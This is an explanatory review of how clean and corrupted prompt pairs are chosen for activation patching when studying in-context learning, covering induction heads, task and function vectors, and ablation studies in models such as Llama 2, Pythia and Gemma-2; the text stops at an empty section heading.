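# Choosing clean and corrupted prompts for activation patching of in-context learning

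## Activation patching and the two accounts of in-context learning

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular output. An experimenter runs a language model on one prompt and saves some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The experimenter then runs the same model on a different prompt and, partway through, overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten activations carried information that the output depends on.

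Activation patching is used to study in-context learning, in which a model performs a task revealed only by examples or regularities in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The usual illustration is a few-shot prompt, which gives a short list of worked examples and then an unanswered query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, give the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a language model can complete with "Yellow" even though no instruction names the task and "Yellow" doesn't appear in the prompt. Other regularities, such as a repeated passage or a list of the stops on a random walk through a graph, can also make later tokens easier to predict than earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure in-context learning in this broader sense, as the model's prediction error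 at the 500th token minus its error at the 50th.

Researchers disagree about how models learn in context. On the copying account, a model looks up what followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On the inference account, it forms a representation of the task behind the examples and applies that to the new input. The two accounts often predict the same output, so outputs alone can't show which is right. Activation patching lets researchers intervene on the model's internal activations, but it always compares two prompts, and a badly chosen pair can make either account look right.

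### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own position. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. A stack of layers then updates it; Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 of them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the update at position i and layer j as

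hᵢ(j) = hᵢ(j−1) + fⱼ(h₁(j−1), …, hᵢ(j−1))

The layer computes an update from the vectors at the current position and all earlier positions, then adds it to the current vector. Later positions therefore don't affect earlier ones.

Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to them) and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream at the current position. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the model predicts from the last position, anything the examples contribute has to reach that position through attention,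 so many patching experiments intervene there.

### One patching experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with factual recall. The clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is the same except for a change that alters the answer. In this example it is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

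1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its output for comparison.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again as the target run. At one chosen place, such as the output of one attention head or the residual stream at one layer and position, overwrite the activation with the cached one. Let the model compute everything downstream as usual.
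4. Read off the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".

Repeating the last two steps for every head or layer shows where a patch changes the behaviour. This procedure, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break it.

Activation patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that handle the leader's identity. It misses components that prepare the model to answer with a country, because they do the same work on both prompts and the patch replaces their activations with equivalent ones. Similarly, if two few-shot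 prompts both show antonyms, patching misses the components that recognize antonyms, however important they are.

To score a patch, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference: the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The normalized patching effect expresses the change as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

normalized patching effect = (patched score − target score) ÷ (source score − target score)

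A normalized effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's difference. Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 16 and "Rome" 10, a difference of +6, while the corrupted run gives them 10 and 14, a difference of −4. After a patch, the logits are 13 and 11, a difference of +2. The patch has covered 6 of the 10 points between the runs, so its normalized effect is 0.6.

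Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference more than probability, because a component's contribution adds to the logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But they point out that the logit difference can give a false positive. If a patch leaves the logit for "Paris" at 10 and only lowers the one for "Rome" from 14 to 10, the difference rises from −4 to 0 and the patch scores 0.4, though it has carried over no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately shows that only "Rome" changed.

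### The copying account

Olsson and colleagues proposed that most in-context learning in large models may come from induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely.

The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two make up the induction circuit. The previous-token head writes information about each token into the residual stream of the next position, so the position of "sat" contains information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position with matching information, which is that of "sat", and copies "sat" to the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides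 this process into five necessary computations: attending to the previous token, copying it, routing the right information to the induction head, matching, and copying the result out.

For small models the evidence is causal. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. A one-layer transformer cannot build a two-step circuit, and its in-context learning does not improve suddenly during training. When they changed the architecture so that each attention head could mix information about the previous token into its matching step, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too. They say their evidence for large models with MLPs was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes the circuit as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model.

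Few-shot prompts are a problem for the literal form of the account. In the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", the current token is the arrow, and "cold" and "short" followed earlier arrows. A head that copies literally would promote one of those tokens, but the correct answer is "slow".

Olsson and colleagues reply that induction heads can also work by similarity. Such a head completes A′ B′ … A with B, where A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B in some internal representation. They found heads like this in a 13-billion-parameter model. One handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "January kiwi: 1", in which the number encodes the combination of categories (month and animal, month and fruit). At the colon of a new line, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. It also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction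 head. Another head helped translate between English, French and German.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy whole lexical units and carry out tasks such as word-level translation. When the token heads were ablated (their contribution removed), models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. These findings make the copying account more plausible for few-shot tasks, but also harder to distinguish from the other account, because a head that picks up a word's meaning so that the model can express it in Spanish is copying something other than a token in the prompt.

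### The inference account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the training data. Documents have a hidden common theme or format, which they call a latent concept, and a model that predicts text well must infer it. A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" points to the same concept, so the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their notation:

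p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. More examples concentrate the weight on the right concept. If every example is ten times as probable under the antonym concept as under a rival concept, three independent examples multiply the odds in favour of antonyms by a thousand. In the limit, the right concept has all the weight, and the model predicts what that concept implies.

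Xie and colleagues prove such a result, but for an idealized setting. They assume that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states), that the model fits this text perfectly, and that the prompt's concept could be learned in training and is distinct enough from the others. Their experiments use a small synthetic dataset.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the idea to working language models. Their model combines in-context examples with activation steering, the practice of adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Examples count as evidence for a concept and steering shifts its prior probability, so that

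log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of a persona's answers to yes-or-no questions, the predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The fit is close, but it is to averages of the model's behaviour, and it does not identify which components do the inferring. A mechanism that copies answers from similar examples would also improve with more examples to choose from.

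The two accounts describe in-context learning at different levels, so they are not quite rivals. The induction circuit is a mechanism, while Bayesian inference describes which predictions the model makes, and several mechanisms could approximate it, including attention heads. Hendel and colleagues give the inference account a form that patching can test. They propose that the early layers compress the examples into a "task vector" that does not depend on the query, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. If so, an experimenter should be able to move the task from one prompt to another without moving the query.

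### A test with three outcomes

In one example, the source prompt shows antonyms, "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", and its answer is "slow". The target prompt shows English-to-Spanish translation, "house → casa, dog → perro, wet →", and its answer is "mojado". The experimenter copies the residual stream after some layer from the final arrow of the source run to the final arrow of the target run. Three possible answers from the patched run are of interest.

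If the model now outputs "slow", the patch moved a literal answer. The source run had already computed that answer by the patched layer, and the result doesn't show how. If the model outputs "dry", the patch moved the source's rule, and the later layers applied it to the target's query. No head can have copied "dry" as a token, because the word occurs in neither prompt. If the model still outputs "mojado", the patch moved nothing that matters to the answer.

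Experiments with this structure have produced all three outcomes, depending on the layer. Dumas and colleagues used a German-to-Italian prompt for the word "book" as the source and a French-to-Chinese prompt for "lemon" as the target, each with five examples. After a patch in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the model answered "limone", the Italian for lemon. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) used requests about a text, such as a question about the city in a story. After a patch in the middle layers of Pythia-2.8b, the model answered the source's question about the target's story.

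| Experiment | Target's own answer | Source's rule on target's query | Source's literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | layers 0–11 | layers 12–16 | layers 17–31 |
| Variengien and Winsor, Pythia-2.8b | before layer 13 | layers 15–16 | after layer 27 |

This order makes sense because in early layers the last position has gathered little from the examples, and the layers after the patch can still collect the target's task. In the middle layers the position holds the task but not yet the answer, and in late layers it holds the answer. A researcher who patched only late layers would see only literal answers and might wrongly conclude that the model has no rule that patching can move. Variengien and Winsor found the middle outcome in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, with the probability of the mixed answer reaching at least 70% of the model's normal probability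 for a correct answer. The large models did not show it on an abstract pattern-matching task, the one closest to pure induction.

Dumas and colleagues also tracked a fourth combination, the target's rule applied to the source's query, which would be "rápido" in the antonym example. This combination would appear if the query reached the last position before the task did, and they report that parallel work on factual recall found that reverse order.

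Hendel and colleagues designed their experiment to keep the literal answer out of the patch. They computed the task vector on a prompt that ended in a dummy query, such as "Plum", so any literal answer in the vector would concern plums. They then inserted the vector into a run on "Corn →" with no examples. Across 18 tasks, the patched models kept about 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% for the bare query without a patch. In a harder version, the target prompt contained examples of a conflicting task. When the examples called for the last item of a list and the inserted vector was for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

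So patching does, in some sense, move rules. How much this supports the inference account depends on what the moved vector contains. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. A combination of "hot → cold" and "tall → short" might act like one more antonym example, without separately representing the rule. In Variengien and Winsor's retrieval tasks, the correct answer usually appears in the target's text. Patching there moved a request, which the late layers may well have fulfilled by copying the answer.

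The outcome "mojado" must be interpreted with the same care. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that in some tasks, patching the positions of the example answers worked better than patching the last position. In such a task, a patch at the final arrow could change little even though the model had represented the rule, because the representation was spread over other positions.

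*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) refines the test by distinguishing the type of task from the particular pairings in the prompt. One patch carries activations from a prompt that pairs names with foods into one that pairs names with sports. Another carries them from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs him with tennis. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses small transformers trained on sequences of states, for which the correct probabilities can be computed. It compares the patched model's predictions with those of a predictor that infers the task from one sequence and predicts from the current state of the other. This extends the "dry" outcome from a single word to a whole distribution of predictions.

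### Pairs that cannot decide

The test works only if a moved answer and a moved rule would produce different outputs. Suppose that the target prompt also ends in "fast". The source's literal answer is "slow", and applying the source's rule to the target's query also gives "slow", so a patch that produces "slow" is equally compatible with both explanations. A better metric would not help, because the normalized patching effect, say 0.9, would be the same in either case.

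Experimenters commonly keep the query fixed and corrupt only the examples, so that the two prompts are closely matched. This is sensible for other purposes, but here it makes the two outcomes coincide by construction. They can also coincide some of the time when a task has few possible answers. If every answer is "positive" or "negative", two different queries will often share one. The rule's output can also match the target's own answer, when both tasks give the same output for the query. Variengien and Winsor excluded this case from their datasets by requiring that different requests about the same text have different answers. Dumas and colleagues checked that the words they compared had no first token in common, since the model's next-token prediction covers only the first token.

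Even with a good pair of prompts, a logit difference compares only two words. If "slow" rises relative to "mojado", the difference doesn't show what happened to "dry", so the experimenter has to record the logits of all three words, along with the probability of "dry" before the patch.

Several other choices affect what such an experiment can show. The direction of the patch matters because an activation that suffices to restore an answer may not be necessary for it. The corruption may remove the task, the link between inputs and outputs, or the examples altogether. The clean prompt may carry more than the task, such as a format or a set of likely answers, and a patch will transfer that too. When the prompts differ in length or order, the experimenter must also decide which positions correspond. A patched run is also a hybrid, here with translation examples at the earlier positions and an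 antonym task at the last. Variengien and Winsor compared their patched runs with ordinary prompts that joined the same question to the same story, and found that the late components behaved similarly, with a relative difference below 12%. Other patches can leave the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

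## Breaking or restoring the behaviour: induction heads and function-vector heads

Denoising shows whether an activation is sufficient for a behaviour, and noising shows whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. This matters for in-context learning because a model may be able to reach the same answer both by copying and by inference, so the direction of the patch can determine which explanation the experiment seems to support.

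### Two routes to one answer

Take a model with two sets of attention heads, copying heads and inference heads. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.90 on the clean prompt and 0.10 on the corrupted prompt, and the two sets of heads account for the whole difference. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Suppose either route suffices, so the probability is still 0.85 when one set of heads is clean and the other is corrupted. Noising the copying heads then lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, a normalized patching effect of 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 6%. Denoising the same heads raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.85, an effect of 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 94%.

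Now suppose the model needs both routes, and either one alone gives a probability of only 0.15. Noising the copying heads lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.15, an effect of 94%, while denoising them raises it from 0.10 to 0.15, an effect of 6%.

| | Noising the copying heads | Denoising the copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Either route suffices | 6%: copying seems not to matter | 94%: copying seems to explain everything |
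| Both routes needed | 94%: copying seems to explain everything | 6%: copying seems not to matter |

All four conclusions are false, as repeating the patch on the inference heads shows. Those heads get exactly the same scores, and two effects of 94% can't both be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100%.

In this model, noising the copying heads and denoising the inference heads also produce the same state: inference clean, copying corrupted. The two experiments are one run, scored once against 0.90 and once against 0.10. There are only four states to measure, so a researcher can report all of them and calculate

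interaction = both clean − copying only − inference only + neither

If either route suffices, this comes to 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.10 = −0.70. If the model needs both, it is 0.90 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.10 = +0.70. The value is negative when the routes can substitute for each other and positive when they depend on each other.

Heimersheim and Nanda call these structures OR gates and AND gates, and both occur in real transformers. Some models have backup heads, which perform a function only after an experimenter disrupts the heads that normally perform it. The compensation is usually partial. In one case they cite, it replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a head that adds 2 to a logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

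An AND structure can also arise when one component feeds another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components, so the head does not need to be restored as well.

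The same thing could happen in a few-shot prompt. If a late head extracts the task from information that induction heads supplied earlier, denoising the late head alone restores the answer. A researcher might then attribute to inference what copying did in earlier layers. When the clean and corrupted prompts differ in fewer respects, there is less to restore, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

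### Finding heads that carry a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a denoising test for heads that carry a task. Unlike ordinary denoising, it patches in an activation averaged over many clean prompts.

For each task t, they collect few-shot prompts of the form p = [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q], where x_q is the query and y_q its correct answer. They keep only prompts on which the model ranks y_q highest. Each shuffled-label prompt p̃ keeps the same template, inputs and outputs, but pairs the inputs with the outputs at random. If the clean prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, wet → dry, fast →", a shuffled version is "hot → short, tall → dry, wet → cold, fast →".

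1. Run the model on the clean prompts and record each head's output a(p) at the last token. Average it over the prompts for the task: ā_t = (1/|P_t|) Σ a(p), where P_t is the set of clean prompts.
2. Run the model on a shuffled-label prompt and note the probability of the correct answer.
3. Run the shuffled-label prompt again with one head's output at the last token replaced by ā_t. The change is the head's causal indirect effect: CIE(a | p̃) = P(y_q | p̃, a := ā_t) − P(y_q | p̃).
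4. Average this over the shuffled-label prompts of each task, and then over all tasks, to get the average indirect effect: AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃_t|) Σ CIE(a | p̃). Here T is the set of tasks and P̃_t the set of shuffled-label prompts for task t.

If the model assigns "slow" a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.26 in the patched run, the causal indirect effect is 0.06. The heads with the highest average effects are the function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues took the top 10 of 448 heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the top 20 in Llama 2 7B. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs, v_t = Σ ā_t.

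They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Over six tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled-label prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%, and on queries without any examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B the corresponding gains were from 52.3% to 96.5% and from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test queries were ones that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so the figures show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. (The baselines on shuffled prompts are far above zero partly because wrong pairings can still reveal a task.)

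The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym of x appeared in 0.3% of completions. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 67.7%. Copying from the prompt can't explain this increase. Function vectors often encode the kind of word a task calls for, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

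This is strong evidence that a vector is sufficient to trigger a task, but it doesn't show whether the model normally depends on these heads alone or which earlier components supply their input.

### How averaging favours task heads

Averaging over many queries keeps the literal answer out of the patch, as the dummy query does in Hendel and colleagues' experiment. But it also biases the test against heads that copy.

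We can write a head's output on prompt pᵢ as a(pᵢ) = c_t + sᵢ, where c_t is common to all prompts for the task and sᵢ is specific to that prompt. The average output over n prompts is then c_t plus the mean of the sᵢ. If the sᵢ vary independently around zero, their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 prompts, this mean is typically a tenth as large as a single sᵢ, while c_t is unchanged.

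Suppose a copying head adds 4 to the correct answer's logit on each of 100 clean prompts, and each prompt has a different answer. Averaged over the prompts, its output adds only 0.04 to each answer's logit. Suppose also that a task head's output leads later layers to raise the correct answer's logit by 1, whatever the query. Averaging preserves this effect, so the task head gets a far higher score, even though the copying head contributed four times as much on every clean prompt.

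Tasks with few possible answers are a partial exception. If the answers are only "positive" and "negative", a copying head's average output promotes both labels but doesn't help the model choose between them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates recognizing the set of labels from learning which input goes with which label.

Shuffling the labels in a prompt keeps them visible but breaks the pairing between inputs and labels, so in that paper's terms the score is high mainly for heads that restore the learning of the pairing.

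Two other features of the procedure limit what it can find. It patches only the last token, so it doesn't measure the effect of heads that act at the positions of the examples, such as previous-token heads. It also averages over tasks, so a head with an effect of 0.40 on one task out of forty, and none on the others, scores 0.01.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a case where the omission matters. The examples in the prompt show off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high. With 16 examples, the intact model followed this rule on 86% of new sums. After the researchers ablated six heads, it followed the rule on 0% and gave the ordinary sum on 100%. These six heads write the "+1" at the equals sign, yet none of them is in the set of function-vector heads. The averaging over tasks may explain why. The loss of prompt-specific tokens probably doesn't, because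 these heads carry a function rather than a copied token.

Patching from a single clean run avoids the averaging, but it can again confuse a copied answer with a transferred task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) pairs "tree:noun, run:verb, quickly:adverb, ire:" with "tree:adverb, run:noun, quickly:verb, ire:" and patches each head's output directly from the clean run. A head that had copied "noun" would keep its effect under this patch, and because both prompts end in "ire", the pair can't show whether a head carries the answer or the task.

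### Function vectors from single prompts

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing single-prompt vectors on different queries. They sum the outputs of the function-vector heads on one prompt and add the result to the residual stream of prompts that contain only a query. They score the vector by the model's accuracy over a set of these query-only prompts. A literal answer carried over from the source prompt would be wrong for most of the other queries.

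They also asked how the examples in a prompt combine. By masking attention, they let the last token read only the query and the i-th example, which gave them a separate vector vᵢ for each example. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

The weights depend on an example's position in the prompt and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In the main results, for Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructed and original vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). The reconstructed vector also recovered most of the original's effect on accuracy.

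A sum of contributions from separate examples resembles retrieval and supports the conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. But the way the heads weight the examples fits the inference account better. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous. If the task is to capitalize a word, "Paris → Paris" also fits the rule "repeat the word", while "apple → Apple" doesn't. The function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, especially when information from earlier examples could reach later ones. Token matching alone would not explain this extra attention to the informative examples.

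To find out why this improved the vectors, the researchers independently varied where the heads attended and what information they picked up there. They measured all four combinations, as in the two-route example, and found that better attention gave the most consistent improvement. Changes in the information helped only in some cases.

However, the single-prompt vectors don't fully remove the bias against copying. Wang and colleagues chose their heads by a procedure close to the one Todd and colleagues used, so the vectors leave out any copying head that the procedure missed.

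### Two ablation studies

Researchers have also compared the two kinds of head by removing (ablating) them. Like noising, ablation shows what the model needs, but it is less selective because it can remove everything a head contributes, not only what differs between two prompts.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find induction heads, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. They then ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B) by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

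In their pattern tasks, the model labels a sequence "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it doesn't. For example, the sequence "X H X H" counts as repetition. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The table shows Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy after ten examples.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
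| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

In a further experiment, they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Blocking this attention in 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they removed the heads entirely. This is good evidence that the attention pattern matters, and not some unrelated function of the same heads.

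The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut that benefit by 63.8% on a task of recognizing subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. They note that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

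Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads on repeated random tokens and function-vector heads by their causal indirect effect on 26 tasks, then tested ablation on 19 other tasks. They ablated between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts.

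The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score. Removing the top heads of either kind therefore removes some of the other mechanism too.

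With no correction for this, ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which still reduced it more than ablating random heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now did about as little harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they were similar.

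### Where the disagreement comes from

Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of their disagreement with earlier work to how researchers measure in-context learning. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares prediction errors at the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same reversal in three newer models.

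This explains the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy on few-shot prompts. Model size doesn't explain it either, because induction heads mattered less in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, yet Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in even bigger models. The values used to replace the heads' outputs are also an unlikely cause. An average over English text may remove more than an average over few-shot prompts, but Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they used zeros or the outputs of other heads.

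How overlapping heads are handled matters more. Crosbie and Shutova didn't check how many of their induction heads were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt didn't exclude the overlapping heads, they also found that induction heads mattered, so the results agree to that extent. They infer that the damage came from heads with function-vector properties. That is plausible, but a head that does both jobs might matter for either, and leaving it out of the ablation doesn't show which.

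The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the correct answer was always one of a few labels that had already appeared in the examples, so a head could solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt's collection includes antonyms and translation, where the answer is normally absent from the prompt.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* compares an ordinary model with one trained in a way that discourages copying. On standard few-shot prompts, the second model was more accurate on 13 of the 22 tasks with a significant difference. When the prompts excluded the correct answer from the examples, it was more accurate on 26 of 28. Part of the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy had come from copying answers in the examples.

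Yin and Steinhardt also used different criteria to choose the two kinds of heads. They picked function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, which is close to the outcome they later measured, even though the test tasks were different. They picked induction heads by attention to random tokens, a score that may overlook concept induction heads. Feucht and colleagues found that ablating concept induction heads destroyed Llama 2 7B's performance on semantic tasks, so a small effect from literal induction heads is weak evidence against copying in the broader sense.

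Redundancy also limits the conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy is 0.90 when the model is intact and 0.10 when it is fully corrupted, and that function-vector heads alone keep it at 0.85 and induction heads alone at 0.40. Removing the induction heads would lower accuracy by 6% of the gap between the intact and corrupted scores, and removing the function-vector heads would lower it by 63%. Restoring only the induction heads would recover 38% of the gap. Yin and Steinhardt's results are consistent with this kind of circuit. They show that large models can still learn in context without literal induction heads while the function-vector heads are intact, but not that induction heads contribute nothing.

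Ablating a group of heads shows only their net effect, which can hide opposing effects within the group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some candidate function-vector heads promote the demonstrated task and others work against it. Setting the outputs of these two kinds of head to zero has opposite effects on accuracy.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tasks and the treatment of overlapping heads. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks on the same models, while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, would help separate the two. The choice of tasks would be the better explanation if accuracy still collapsed, and the overlap would be if accuracy held up.

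### Heads that change during training

The correlation between the two scores may originate in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

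Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model learns induction, a simple copying mechanism, early in training, and that some induction heads later develop into something more general. This fits the timing of few-shot accuracy, which began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards. Another possibility is that these heads keep doing induction but also take on other work, which lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable harm. But some of those heads had low induction scores throughout training, which their suggestion doesn't explain.

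A stronger test would be to interfere with induction during training and check whether function-vector heads still form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* comes close to this by training models to copy less. Function-vector heads still developed in these models, and still mattered for tasks where the model has to produce the answer rather than copy it. Function-vector heads therefore don't seem to need strong copying ability to form, though weaker induction could still have helped them develop.

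## Corruptions that change one thing at a time: few-shot tasks in Gemma-2

Replacing the examples in a prompt with random words removes far more information than shuffling their labels, so patching with the two corruptions can identify different attention heads as important in the same model. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman et al., 2025) compares a graded series of corruptions in Google's Gemma-2, mainly the 2-billion-parameter version.

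The five tasks were Copying (repeat a word), Capitalization, Present-Past (give → gave), Country-Capital and Person-Sport (Kasey Keller → soccer). Gemma-2 is 88–100% accurate on them. Most prompts had three or ten examples, and each task had 100 test queries.

### Four corruptions of one prompt

Suppose the clean prompt is "France → Paris, Canada → Ottawa, Germany →", with the answer "Berlin". The table gives four corrupted versions of the kinds that Bakalova and colleagues used, with mostly invented words. (Their prompts had a tab in place of each arrow and a line break between examples.)

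| Corruption | Prompt | Template | Token counts | Word types | Pairing | Specific tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | table → cloud, river → button, spoon → | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Wrong pairs | France → London, Canada → Beijing, Germany → | kept | kept | kept | lost | inputs and query kept |
| Other valid pairs | Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Germany → | kept | kept | kept | kept | only the query kept |
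| Changed output type | France → cloud, Canada → button, Germany → | kept | kept | inputs only | lost | inputs and query kept |

Bakalova and colleagues matched the number of tokens in every input and output, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

A single corruption usually removes several things at once, but comparing two of them can isolate one:

effect of specific tokens = accuracy with clean examples − accuracy with other valid pairs

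effect of pairing = accuracy with other valid pairs − accuracy with wrong pairs

effect of output type = accuracy with wrong pairs − accuracy with changed outputs

The second and third comparisons also change some specific tokens, but the first shows whether that matters. A researcher who used only random words would measure all these effects and the effect of the input type together, and could easily attribute the total to the pairing. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses an intermediate corruption that changes "Hot → Cold, Big → Small" to "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". This removes the antonym relation, but it also replaces the adjectives in the inputs with nouns.

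### Cutting single connections

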